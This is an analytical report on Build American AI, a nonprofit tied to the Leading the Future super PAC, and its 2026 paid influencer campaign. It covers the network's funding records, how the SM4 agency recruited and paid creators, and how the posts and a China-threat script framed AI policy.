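# Build American AI's paid influencer campaign: structure and messaging

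## Build American AI and the people who fund its network

Build American AI is a US nonprofit that campaigns for policies the artificial intelligence industry wants. In spring 2026 it paid social media creators, through an agency called SM4, to promote American AI and investment in it. By 1 May it was seeking creators who would present China's progress in AI as a threat. That day the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed the campaign in WIRED, in "A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat". Most of what is publicly known about the campaign comes from her article. Build American AI itself is better documented, because it belongs to a network whose main committee must file accounts with the US government.

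### Who has to report what

That main committee, Leading the Future, is a super PAC (political action committee). A super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, labour unions and other committees, and it spends the money independently of the candidates it wants to help or hurt (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). It must disclose its donors and payments in reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes them.

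Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit "social welfare" organisation under the US tax code. It may campaign on issues and need not name its donors publicly. It can also run ads that praise or attack a candidate's record on AI. According to the Washington news outlet NOTUS, as long as the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to file a yearly return with the tax authority stating how much it raised in total.

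This is why such spending is called "dark money". In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on political spending, applies the term to groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. Journalists use it more loosely, for any political spending whose original donors stay hidden. The looser sense fits here because the creator campaign was issue advocacy, which promoted an industry and did not ask for votes.

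Under the two sets of rules, only some of the nonprofit's funding can be traced. A super PAC's gift to a nonprofit appears in the super PAC's report, but no public record names a company or billionaire that gives to the nonprofit directly.

### Leading the Future and its offshoots

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and announced $100 million in backing. Its two leaders come from opposite parties. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes Josh Vlasto as a former aide to the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt as Mitt Romney's former digital director, who now heads the conservative consulting firm Targeted Victory. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which helped unseat a senator sceptical of crypto in 2024. Leading the Future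 hoped to repeat that success for AI.

The network's pitch has included China since its launch statement, which promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or keep AI's benefits from reaching people. In April 2026, as the first creators were posting, Moffatt and Vlasto were still presenting light regulation as crucial to the race with China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). So the theme that Build American AI later offered to creators was about eight months old and came from the network, not the agencies.

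Leading the Future passes most of its money to other committees. Think Big spends on Democrats and American Mission on Republicans, and each aims its ads at its own party's voters. Koltai found a Think Big ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission ad that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior", and neither ad mentioned AI. A state-level committee, American Mission Florida, joined them in early 2026. Another super PAC, Building the Future, followed at the end of August to back candidates who favour data centers.

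Build American AI is the network's issue advocacy group. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* announced it on 29 October 2025 as an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future. It would promote the industry's legislative programme in Congress and the states, with an advertising budget of at least $10 million to last until spring. Nathan Leamer became its executive director. The nonprofit and the super PAC are formally separate, but the separation is weak in practice. Moffatt and Vlasto, who run the super PAC, spoke to Axios for the nonprofit's launch, and reporters attributed the first large campaign to the super PAC, while Leamer spoke for the campaign.

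### One national law in place of fifty

That campaign began on 24 November 2025 and cost $10 million by the group's own account. Its only demand was that Congress write a national AI law. CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* lists television, digital and social media ads, plus a plan to generate 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week.

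The demand is for federal preemption, under which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Several states had already passed AI laws. California had several, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which sets safety protocols for the largest AI companies. Companies complain that a "patchwork" of such laws would subject them to different rules in each state. In 2025 the House passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium after objections from both parties. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. By November the White House and congressional Republicans were trying again. They planned to put preemption into a spending bill that Congress could not easily refuse, and a draft executive order included a threat to withhold federal money from states. President Trump had publicly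 called for one federal standard six days before the campaign started, and Leamer posted a photograph of himself at the White House the same day.

Few people in this dispute oppose a national standard in itself. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, told CNBC that he strongly agreed the country should eventually have one. Leading the Future had just made him its first election target. He objected to blocking state laws before Congress had replaced them with anything. Whether preemption would lead to regulation or to none depends on what the national law contains, and the network has said little about that. Leading the Future's spokesman speaks of a "strong, responsible" framework. Rozen (2026) notes in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* that the group also opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". NOTUS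 calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. That is harsh, but if the group wanted strong national rules, it could have spent some of the $10 million describing them.

### The donors on record

Nearly all the publicly traceable money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The table combines Leading the Future's FEC filing for August to December 2025 (*Report of Receipts and Disbursements*, 2026) with NOTUS's reporting and later entries in Citation Needed's campaign finance tracker, *Leading the Future*.

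| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway, an investor | Think Big | $500,000 |
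| Late 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz's founders | Leading the Future | $25 million |

The 2025 filing lists $25 million from a16z's management company, then $12.5 million beside the name of each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The founders' entries attribute the firm's gift to its partners and add no money. The total for the period confirms this, because $50.1 million covers only the Brockmans' $25 million, Perplexity's $100,000 and one $25 million gift from a16z. Koltai puts the network's funding from the Brockmans, the firm and its founders at $125 million. The correct figure on the public record is $75 million, and the extra $50 million is probably the a16z money counted twice.

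Leading the Future's own fundraising totals are much higher than those in the filings. In January 2026 it said the whole network, including the nonprofit, had raised $125 million. By April it put the total at more than $140 million, counting commitments as well as contributions. The stated total grew by about $15 million between the two announcements, but the super PAC alone received $25 million in new money from a16z in those months, so the January figure must have included pledges that were paid later. According to Rozen, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the Brockmans had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. Leading the Future declined to comment.

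The $51 million the group said it had available in April is better supported, because it matches the super PAC's bank balance on 31 March, which Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* puts at $51.14 million. The figure excludes any money Build American AI held.

### How much reached the nonprofit

Published accounts disagree about how much Leading the Future gave Build American AI. NOTUS reported that the super PAC gave $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and the nonprofit in 2025. The filing lists the first two payments, both on 15 December, but shows only a $500,000 donation to Build American AI, dated 9 October, twenty days before Axios announced the group. The super PAC paid out $11.04 million in the whole period, which is too little to include a third $5 million payment.

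Leading the Future did not make up the difference before the creators began to post. According to Transformer's figures, the super PAC had spent $24.39 million from its founding to 31 March 2026, so it spent about $13.35 million in the first quarter. Axios reports where $13 million of that went: $5 million to each of the two party-specific super PACs and $3 million to the Florida committee. That left about $350,000 for everything else, including lawyers and consultants. Leading the Future can therefore have given Build American AI no more than about $850,000 by the eve of the campaign, and probably gave it little beyond the original half million. The next quarter looks much the same. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the group sent $20 million to Think Big and American Mission and ended June with $31.5 million, which is roughly the March balance less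 those two transfers.

The nonprofit announced a $10 million campaign within seven weeks of receiving its $500,000. At the end of August 2026, when it opened a campaign in favour of data centers, it had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. Leading the Future had paid out roughly $52 million by early November, including $40 million to Think Big and American Mission and $3 million to the Florida committee. That leaves about $9 million for all other purposes since the super PAC began, so at least four-fifths of the nonprofit's $50 million came from other sources.

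An earlier sign of this other money came in January 2026, when the network said it had $70 million in hand. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) counted $49.6 million across the committees that report to the FEC. Some part of the network that does not file there held the other $20 million, and Build American AI is the obvious candidate. If so, the nonprofit began the year of the creator campaign with about forty times what the super PAC is known to have given it.

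### Companies, executives and investors

Critics have called the network "OpenAI-funded". OpenAI and Palantir, the data analysis company, told WIRED that they had not funded Leading the Future or Build American AI. OpenAI also said in a blog post that the Brockmans' donations were personal.

The filings support the companies' account of the super PAC, listing neither OpenAI nor Palantir as a donor. OpenAI's name appears only in the employer field of Brockman's entry on the FEC form. Palantir has an even weaker connection through Joe Lonsdale, one of its founders, whose firm Lonsdale Enterprises gave $250,000 to American Mission, about one three-hundredth of what Leading the Future collected.

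The confusion is understandable because some sources mix company and personal donations. Citation Needed adds up donations by "related companies", which places an AI company beside a $25 million gift from two individuals. The Campaign Legal Center writes that developers "like OpenAI and Anthropic" and individuals including Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz have together given over $180 million to industry groups, without separating company money from personal money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses the more exact phrase "bankrolled by the president of OpenAI and its investors", which the records support, since a16z holds a stake in OpenAI. The records do not support "OpenAI-funded", which also omits the larger donor, since a16z and its founders gave two-thirds of the super PAC's contributions and the Brockmans gave a third. Among companies that make AI products, only Perplexity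 gave to Leading the Future under its own name.

The distinction between Brockman's money and OpenAI's is clear, and reports should get it right, but it is much less useful for judging whose interests the money serves. Brockman stands to gain if OpenAI does well, and OpenAI itself had backed the moratorium on state laws. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Rozen that industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" while funding a super PAC against candidates who want it. Brockman said publicly in 2025 that being in favour of AI does not mean being against regulation.

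All of this concerns the super PAC, Leading the Future. No filing contradicts the companies' denials about Build American AI, the nonprofit that ran the creator campaign, but no filing could confirm them either. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) describes the nonprofit as "backed by Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president". The documents support that description for the $500,000 that Leading the Future donated to the nonprofit. By 9 October 2025 the super PAC had received contributions only from a16z, the Brockmans and Perplexity, so their money must have paid for the donation. The same people may have given the nonprofit tens of millions more directly, and so may other investors, or AI companies that have issued no denial because nobody has asked them. The nonprofit's tax returns will eventually show a total for each year but won't publicly name donors, so nobody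 can learn whose money paid the creators unless a donor chooses to come forward.

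## How creators were recruited, briefed and paid

Build American AI recruited creators through the influencer marketing agency SM4, which invited them to take part and passed on the nonprofit's instructions. Creators who accepted made the posts and published them on their own accounts. The posts are public, and the instructions became known because SM4 sent them to a reporter. The terms between the nonprofit and the agency remain private.

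### From the sponsor to the post

Those terms presumably covered the budget, the audiences and the agency's fee. Sponsors that report to the Federal Election Commission disclose slightly more. The Nightly's *The new dark money*, drawing on a Washington Post analysis, found that the Democratic National Committee and Kamala Harris's campaign had paid nearly $4 million to one firm, Village Marketing Agency. Such filings list the agency but often not the creators, because the agency divides the money or sends it through subcontractors. Build American AI files no such reports, so outsiders don't know even the total it paid SM4.

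The next step was the brief, which WIRED attributes, along with its sample lines, to Build American AI. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a statement by critics of the big technology companies, reprints the relevant passages at length. The China message therefore came from the client, not from SM4. SM4 also had a list of example posts that a newcomer could use as models. Any creator who received the offer could read this material and show it to others.

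WIRED names two creators from the campaign's first phase, Megan Linke and Uche Madson. Both marked their posts as ads, but neither named Build American AI, so followers could not tell from the posts who had paid for them.

Agencies like SM4 are a regular part of political advertising, but outsiders rarely examine them. CADE's *New CDT report maps how influencers are reshaping US political messaging* summarises a study by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, on the talent agencies, matching platforms and marketing firms that connect political groups with creators. These companies help clients reach particular communities, handle payments and sometimes coordinate what creators post. SM4 fits that description, but the coverage does not identify its owners or other clients.

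The public can learn much more about paid influencer campaigns when the law requires disclosure, as a race for governor of California shows. In May 2026 The Shade Room, a gossip account with 28 million Instagram followers, promoted candidate Tom Steyer's criticism of a media merger. Spending documents later showed that his campaign had paid the account $25,000. Semafor also obtained the campaign's brief, which listed policies to highlight, sample content and target audiences, including women aged 18 to 54, Black voters and liberals who were "not leftist". His team worked through creator management agencies and a digital firm, Group Project Digital, which set up a marketplace where creators could find the work.

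The steps in California were much the same as Build American AI's, but reporters there could match a payment to an account. For Build American AI, two named posts are known from the first phase and one price from the second, and no public record connects the posts to the price.

### How the campaign came to light

SM4 accidentally exposed the campaign by inviting Taylor Lorenz to take part. She then wrote the WIRED article. Lorenz is a creator as well as a journalist, with a newsletter, a podcast and regular videos, so she would turn up on an agency's list of possible recruits. But she was a poor choice, because in 2025 she had reported for WIRED on Chorus, a programme that paid liberal creators. That November, Lorenz (2025), in *Right-wing influencers earn higher fees for sponsored posts than left-wing counterparts*, attacked political money for creators on both the left and the right, and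 said she had no advertising deals. SM4 was probably contacting creators in bulk, since anyone there who had read her recent work was unlikely to have sent her the offer.

Much of this account relies on the article by Lorenz, who plainly dislikes this kind of deal, but the main facts don't depend on her opinion. Several other creators confirmed that they had received similar approaches, the article quotes the brief directly, and Linke and Madson published their posts under their own names.

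The evidence about motive is weaker. An SM4 staffer told Lorenz that the client wanted "a push to mention China and America", and WIRED attributes the claim about a larger goal, subtly shifting public debate, to the same staffer. Someone at the agency would know what the client had asked for but might know much less about why, and the staffer may have been making the pitch more appealing to a possible recruit.

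SM4 also made an offer to Josh Murphy, an ecologist, who did not respond. An ecologist does not obviously fit any of the groups the brief describes, which again suggests that the agency approached a wide range of people.

WIRED also reports a claim that SM4 recruited left-wing creators while a partner agency it does not name recruited right-wing ones. The brief supports the claim about SM4, because every group in it is left-leaning. The claim about the partner agency is plausible, because WIRED mentions "marketing agencies" in the plural when it describes the offers, and Leading the Future already splits its election spending by party.

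One candidate for the partner is Urban Legend, a firm that pays right-wing creators per click or action. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* connects the firm to a post naming Build American AI. That suggests a possible tie to the nonprofit but is not evidence of a tie to SM4.

Because the network set out to influence both parties at once, it is not very surprising that a Republican operative answered WIRED's questions about posts for left-leaning audiences, which the Tech Oversight Project found suspicious.

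### Why family and lifestyle accounts

In its brief, Build American AI said it wanted to "extend beyond left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators to left-leaning political commentators, business and tech leaders, and male lifestyle creators. This implies that the group had previously used left-leaning women who posted about lifestyle and family. The two named creators fit that description, as Linke posts about family life and children's sport and Madson posts about motherhood.

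People follow an account like Linke's for advice on running a household, which is much of its value to a political sponsor. They have not come to argue and may avoid political news altogether. According to CADE's summary, the Center for Democracy and Technology's study attributes creators' political usefulness to the qualities that let them sell products: credibility, familiarity and a one-sided sense of friendship. Followers tend to see the creator as a trusted source rather than someone's advocate. A political commentator has less of this advantage because the audience expects advocacy and often follows the commentator because it already shares the commentator's views.

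Political groups were using creators before the AI industry did. Riedl, Lukito and Woolley interviewed 18 people involved in such campaigns, including marketing executives, organisers and creators, and describe how campaigns use creators to reach specific audiences on Instagram and TikTok. In 2024 the Democratic-aligned group Way to Win courted what it called "non-political creators", people known for travel videos, comic sketches or recipes, and gave them material favourable to Harris. A column in The Blaze quotes internal messages in which the group called this work "integral in setting the tone on the Internet". Because the group was praising its own work, the messages are better evidence of what it intended than of what it achieved.

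Companies selling AI products choose creators in the same way. Microsoft lagged far behind OpenAI among women and younger users, so it picked fashion, wellness and lifestyle creators to promote Copilot, according to EMARKETER's *Microsoft enlists Gen Z creators to humanize Copilot*. It went outside technology accounts to reach people who were not yet customers.

Build American AI may have reasoned similarly about politics. President Trump already backed a single national AI law, so the industry had more persuading to do among Democratic voters. This motive is a guess. If the claim about a partner agency is true, the group also tried to reach conservatives.

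A sponsor takes a risk when it puts politics on a family account, since followers may find the post odd. But there is some evidence that a moderate mismatch does no harm. Smith (2024), in *Influencer Dynamics*, measured how closely the text of sponsored Instagram posts resembled each creator's usual posts. Likes and comments, relative to audience size, seemed to peak at moderate similarity and were lower for the sponsored posts most like the creator's usual ones. Smith warns that the pattern may partly reflect very large accounts, which repeat a formula and get less engagement anyway.

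Linke's post combined an ordinary topic for a family account, using AI to stay organised, with a remark about building AI in the United States. A warning about China would be further from her usual topics than from those of a commentator or a technology executive. That may be why Build American AI changed its recruiting list when it changed its message, though the quoted part of the brief doesn't include a reason.

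### What $5,000 a video means

The only fee on record comes from the second phase, when agencies were pitching "deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video", according to WIRED. WIRED does not specify the account size for this offer, and no published document shows that anyone received the money. Nobody has reported what Linke, Madson or other creators earned in the first phase, or how many creators took part. At $5,000 each, the $500,000 that Leading the Future is known to have given the nonprofit would buy 100 videos, before the agency took its share.

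Smith's study provides a benchmark for judging whether the offer was generous. It uses data from a website where creators report what brands paid them and staff verify the reports. Smith took 15,047 accepted deals, added the value of free products to the cash, and divided by the number of posts or other items the brand had asked for. He averaged each creator's follower counts across platforms. The median deal went to a creator with about 10,000 followers and paid about $125 per item. Smith's fitted estimate for an account of that size is $145.

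It is tempting to scale this up. If pay rose in proportion to followers, $5,000 would be the price of a creator with about 345,000 of them. Smith describes the relationship as linear, which seems to invite the calculation, but it is linear only between the logarithms of the two quantities:

log₁₀(pay) = 0.206 + 0.489 × log₁₀(followers)

Pay in dollars is about 1.6 times the follower count raised to the power 0.489, so it grows roughly with the square root of the follower count. Ten times as many followers bring only about three times as much money. The table compares this curve with the proportional rule.

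| Followers | Typical pay per item, from Smith's estimate | Pay if proportional to followers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $145 | $145 |
| 100,000 | $448 | $1,450 |
| 345,000 | $820 | $5,000 |
| 1 million | $1,380 | $14,500 |
| 14 million | $5,000 | $203,000 |

On Smith's curve, $5,000 corresponds to about 14 million followers, forty times the proportional estimate. A marketing rule of thumb, $100 per 10,000 followers, gives 500,000. None of these figures shows whom SM4 was trying to hire. The largest is the least believable description of the recruits because it extends the curve far beyond the median follower count, and the curve was fitted mostly to small accounts. Follower count also explains only about a third of the variation in Smith's logged pay data, so many creators earn much more or much less than the curve implies.

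The estimate is more useful in reverse, to work out what a creator with a known following would normally get. Madson had 412,000 followers, which the curve puts at about $900. An offer of $5,000 to someone like her would have been more than five times the usual rate for a brand deal. Fees have probably changed since Smith collected the data, and a video takes more work than some of the other items in the sample, but $5,000 still looks like good pay for anyone who isn't a star.

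A single $5,000 video would matter a lot to a smaller creator. In Smith's model, a creator with 100,000 followers does best by publishing about one sponsored post every four weeks. At $448 per post, the creator would need about ten months to earn $5,000.

Ordinary advertising also does little to slow such a creator's audience growth. Smith compared identical posts that creators had published on two platforms, with a sponsor's label or mention on only one, and found that sponsorship cut likes by about 19 percent. But for an account of 100,000 followers that would otherwise have gained 1,000, an extra sponsored post still added 18 followers, compared with 39 for an extra unsponsored one.

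Political sponsors generally seem to pay more than brands. According to Tech Policy Press, a Democratic-aligned political committee paid creators $5,000 to $15,000 per post to support Harris in 2024. Build American AI's offer is at the bottom of that range. Crooks and Liars (2026), a political blog summarising a report by MS NOW, describes a smaller deal, in which a marketing agency forwarded an offer of $1,500 to a creator with roughly 100,000 followers for one negative post about a candidate, to run on both Instagram and TikTok. If the two placements are counted separately, the offer is $750 each, compared with $448 on Smith's curve.

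The Steyer campaign's payments were more erratic. It paid $50,000 to Foos Gone Wild, a meme and news account with 3 million Instagram followers, and $25,000 to The Shade Room, which has more than nine times as many. A $5,000 political fee was unremarkable by these standards.

At a flat $5,000, a video with 100,000 views would cost Build American AI $50 per thousand views, and one with a million views would cost $5 per thousand, excluding the agency's fee. A flat price puts the risk of low viewership on the sponsor, while a pay-per-click deal puts it on the creator. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that creators are significantly cheaper than traditional political advertising, but at a flat $5,000 that would be true only for videos that drew enough views.

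In August 2026, OpenAI took about 30 creators to a resort in upstate New York. A video by one of them, Nat Lucy, had fewer than 15,000 views when critics first noticed the trip. At a fee of $5,000, a video with that few views would cost more than $330 per thousand views.

### What AI companies pay for product promotion

Companies promoting their own AI products have offered much larger sums for much more work. Google and Microsoft have paid some creators between $400,000 and $600,000 each, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). Those deals run for several months and usually involve a series of posts or videos. At Build American AI's price of $5,000 per video, the same money would buy 80 to 120 videos, but the number of posts in each deal is not public, so the cost per post could be higher or lower. The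 figure also comes from a single unnamed person familiar with the deals, according to Aftermath's *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers Up To $600,000*.

*AI公司请达人说好话，得加钱了* (2026), a later article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 whose title means roughly "AI companies will have to pay extra for creators' praise", reports a wider range, with leading AI companies offering American creators budgets of five to seven figures in dollars. Some payment is in kind. Rooms at the resort OpenAI chose cost about $2,000 a night, and critics of the trip treated the stay as a fee.

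By the summer of 2026, creators who worked with AI companies were also asking for extra pay for the abuse they might get. One agent told reporters that he might add 20 to 30 percent to a creator's normal rate when the client was a large, well-funded AI company, because followers could turn on the creator. A premium of that size can explain only a small part of Build American AI's $5,000 price. Without it, the rate would still be about $3,800 to $4,200, far above Smith's figure for an account of Madson's size.

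Some creators turn down such deals despite the premium. Shibu cites one who refused because he expected AI to make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living.

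## What creators were asked to say in each phase

In April 2026, the creators working for Build American AI praised American AI in a line or two and otherwise posted much as they usually did. Creators who received later offers were asked to warn about China. The April posts are public. The evidence for the later request is a script, an agency staffer's account of what the client wanted, and some ads the group ran itself.

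### The April posts

WIRED cites a third creator alongside Megan Linke and Uche Madson. AI Directory's summary of the article identifies her as Melissa Strahle, a lifestyle creator who posted an Instagram video on 1 April with an American flag behind her. Strahle had 1.4 million followers there, compared with Madson's 412,000. International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes what must be the same video. The creator stands outdoors in front of the flag, talks about how AI helps in her daily life, and says the US should keep leading the field.

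The table compares the three. Linke's and Madson's words are exact, while Strahle's column is a paraphrase.

| | Melissa Strahle | Megan Linke | Uche Madson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual subject | Lifestyle | Family life and children's sport | Motherhood |
| What AI does for her | Helps in daily life | Helps her stay organised | Nothing in the reported line |
| What the country should do | Keep leading in AI | "it's important we keep building it here in the US" | "it's important we invest in American AI" |
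| Why | No reason reported | "AI is changing everything" | "so America leads the way in AI innovation and job creation" |

All three quoted lines mention the country, but they share no other theme. Strahle and Linke, but not Madson, present AI as something that makes their own lives easier. Only Madson mentions jobs or asks for investment, although Linke's "keep building it here" comes close. The full videos may contain more than reporters quoted, but if the sponsor had required every creator to cover every theme, the quoted lines would probably cover them more evenly. It seems likelier that creators chose among several themes, which would fit with SM4's list of example posts.

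Linke and Madson share one phrase, "it's important we". Linke follows it with building AI in the US and Madson with investing in American AI, so together they come close to saying the sponsor's name, Build American AI, which few of their followers would have recognised.

The "we" in these lines is vague. A parent in Virginia with an Instagram account does not build AI, and her followers can do little to invest in it except buy shares. "We" must mean the country, which can invest in AI by spending public money, attracting private money, or letting companies build with fewer rules. A viewer could agree with Madson while having any or none of these in mind.

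In the reported lines, creators don't mention a bill, a politician, a company or a product, or ask viewers to do anything. That is unusual for an advertisement and for this sponsor, which five months earlier had set out to generate 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in a week. The lines don't mention China either, although "leads the way" implies that others could lead instead. The posts seem intended to make viewers associate the words "American AI" with a pleasant feeling, leaving any request for later.

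### The script about China

The sample script that Build American AI supplied for the second phase, which The Tech Oversight Project reprints from WIRED, is three sentences long and begins with "I just learned". The creator comes across as someone who has just heard some news, much as the viewer is hearing it now, and who has no position to defend. In a way, this would be true of a creator working from the brief, since she would have learned the news there.

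In the script, the creator says that China is "trying really hard to beat the US in AI". If China succeeds, the creator warns, it could get "personal data from me and my kids", and work that belongs in America could go to China. The script ends with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

The step from the rival to the family is where the argument is weakest. Beating the US in AI would ordinarily mean having better models or selling more of them. A Chinese company that was well behind could still collect data from Americans who used its app, and a company that was well ahead might collect none. The script has "it could mean" where an explanation should be. WIRED's example of an offer was for a video on TikTok, the app that Congress in 2024 had told its Chinese owner to sell, or see banned, over fears about Americans' data. Nobody had to win an AI race for that worry to arise. (Whether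 the claims about data and jobs are true is a separate matter from whether the script gives any reason to believe them.)

Jobs come up in both phases. In Madson's post, American AI creates them, while in the script, Chinese AI takes them away. Neither addresses the possibility that American AI will eliminate American jobs, which many people fear and which led one creator to turn down a deal with an AI company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) attributed both parties' silence about AI's threat to jobs to the race with China. On a smaller scale, the script would similarly direct viewers' worries about work toward China.

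The "Team USA" line makes disagreement awkward. It frames the issue as a choice between countries, but a person might want the US to stay ahead of China and also want stricter rules for OpenAI. Unlike the April posts, the script doesn't show anyone using AI.

Under the pitch, creators were to talk about AI while doing something ordinary, such as making breakfast. International Business Times UK mentions cooking and looking after children. Family accounts often use this format, so the video would resemble the rest of the creator's feed. The format also suits the phrase "I just learned", which sounds like something one tells a friend. And viewers don't expect someone doing a chore to explain how a lead in AI results in possession of their children's data.

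The script does not fit well with the recruiting plan in the same brief. Build American AI wanted to move beyond family creators, yet it supplied a line about "me and my kids". WIRED presents the script as one example, so there may have been others for commentators or executives. The group may also have changed its list of recruits before updating its scripts.

### Security, and the missing videos

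The script mentions data and jobs but not national security. The SM4 staffer raised that theme, telling WIRED that the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". WIRED also reports, citing the staffer, that the aim was to present China's progress "as a serious risk to the safety and well-being of Americans". Build American AI made the security case itself in ads on X. This split makes sense, because a warning about national security sounds more natural from a policy group than from a parent cooking, but nobody at the group has said that it was deliberate. International Business Times UK lists national security among the subjects that agencies encouraged creators to raise, but its account is based on WIRED's and so isn't independent confirmation.

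No one, including WIRED, has identified a published video that uses the script. The closest example found since is a post naming Build American AI that Model Republic connects to Urban Legend. Its author had marked it as an ad, so at least one paid post did name the group. But because Urban Legend works with right-wing creators, the post can't be counted as an example of the second phase WIRED described.

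Some creators turned the offer down because, according to International Business Times UK, they were uncomfortable with the heavy focus on China and with making lifestyle content political. WIRED's article may have ended the recruitment before anyone filmed anything. Alternatively, creators may have posted warnings without an ad label or a sponsor's name, in which case outsiders would have had little chance of connecting those posts to Build American AI.

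For the first phase, there are finished posts, and the instructions behind them mostly have to be inferred. For the second, there are instructions but no posts, so the evidence shows that Build American AI offered to pay creators to tell parents that China would take their children's data, but not that it paid anyone to do so.

### Older versions of the argument

The leaders of AI companies had been making the argument about China for at least two years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made it in a Washington Post column in July 2024. He described a choice between AI led by the US and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments. If such governments took the lead, he wrote, they would force American and other companies to share user data. The script's claim about data leaves out this step. One can doubt that China could compel American companies in this way, but Altman's version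 is specific enough to dispute.

In its March 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI argued that using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had recently become popular, endangered privacy because Chinese law can require the company to hand over data. A family could avoid that harm by choosing another company's product, whereas the harm in Altman's column depends on who wins the race. The script describes a harm that sounds more like OpenAI's but, like Altman's column, makes it depend on China winning.

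In the same proposals, OpenAI argued that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome state rules, and asked for federal protection from them. Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of regulations.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, put the contest more starkly, telling CNBC in June 2025 that AI was dangerous and that "either we win or China will win". Palantir sells software to the US military and intelligence agencies, and Karp has long argued that technology companies should help the country fight. At about the same time, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said on his podcast that the armies of the future would consist of drones and robots. But Sacks defined winning commercially. Axios reported that he meant the whole world "consolidates around the American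 tech stack", with other countries running on American chips, software and models.

Altman, Karp and Sacks all wanted the US to win, but they meant different things by winning. Altman was writing about which governments would set the terms for AI, Karp was concerned with military power, and Sacks essentially defined winning as market share. A country could have one of these without the others. A creator can say "Team USA" without choosing among them, but the choice matters a good deal to anyone deciding which policy would help.

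The resemblance does not show that OpenAI or Palantir helped write the script. Both companies deny funding the group, and by 2026 the argument was so common in Washington that a copywriter could have heard it elsewhere.

### From "America must lead" to one national law

A follower who agrees with Madson that America should lead in AI has not agreed to anything about state laws. To get from one to the other, she would have to accept several more claims:

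1. China could take the lead.
2. The outcome depends heavily on how fast American companies can build and sell AI.
3. State AI laws slow those companies down enough to matter.
4. One national law would slow them down less.
5. Whatever people lose when the state laws go is either replaced by the national law or worth less than the speed gained.

The script adds the first claim. The other four, the ones Congress has been arguing about, appear in neither the script nor the reported lines of the April posts.

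A Senate Commerce Committee paper, written to support the 2025 attempt to restrain state AI laws, connects investment in American AI to limits on those laws, a connection the creators left out. It calls for steps against an "unworkable patchwork" of state laws and warns that America risks "ceding its dominance in the global AI race to China" unless Congress acts soon. Congress should therefore "promote investment in American AI innovation and jobs". Madson's line uses almost the same vocabulary: invest, American AI, innovation, job creation. It is very unlikely that she had read the paper, but the phrase was standard in Washington by then. The committee used it to introduce a bill with $500 million attached and restraints on the states. Madson's version, on a motherhood account, didn't mention the bill.

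The third claim most needs evidence. Several states had AI laws by the spring of 2026, and most observers still put the US ahead, at least in the most advanced models. Supporters of a national law can fairly reply that many of those laws were new and that the burden of a patchwork grows as states add to it. But that growing burden is a prediction, and an estimate would make it more convincing. As for the second claim, the US could also lose the race for other reasons. Axios argued in June 2025 that President Trump's trade policies and his treatment of allies were putting a long-term American victory at high risk, so someone concerned only with beating China might start by changing tariff policy.

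Believing that the US must beat China can also lead people to want more regulation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes roughly this view. Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, attacked it in *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, a column for the conservative site The Daily Wire. By his hostile account, Anthropic wants the US to set up a strong safety regime at home first and negotiate with China from that position. He thinks this would create a "regulatory thicket" that only Anthropic could navigate.

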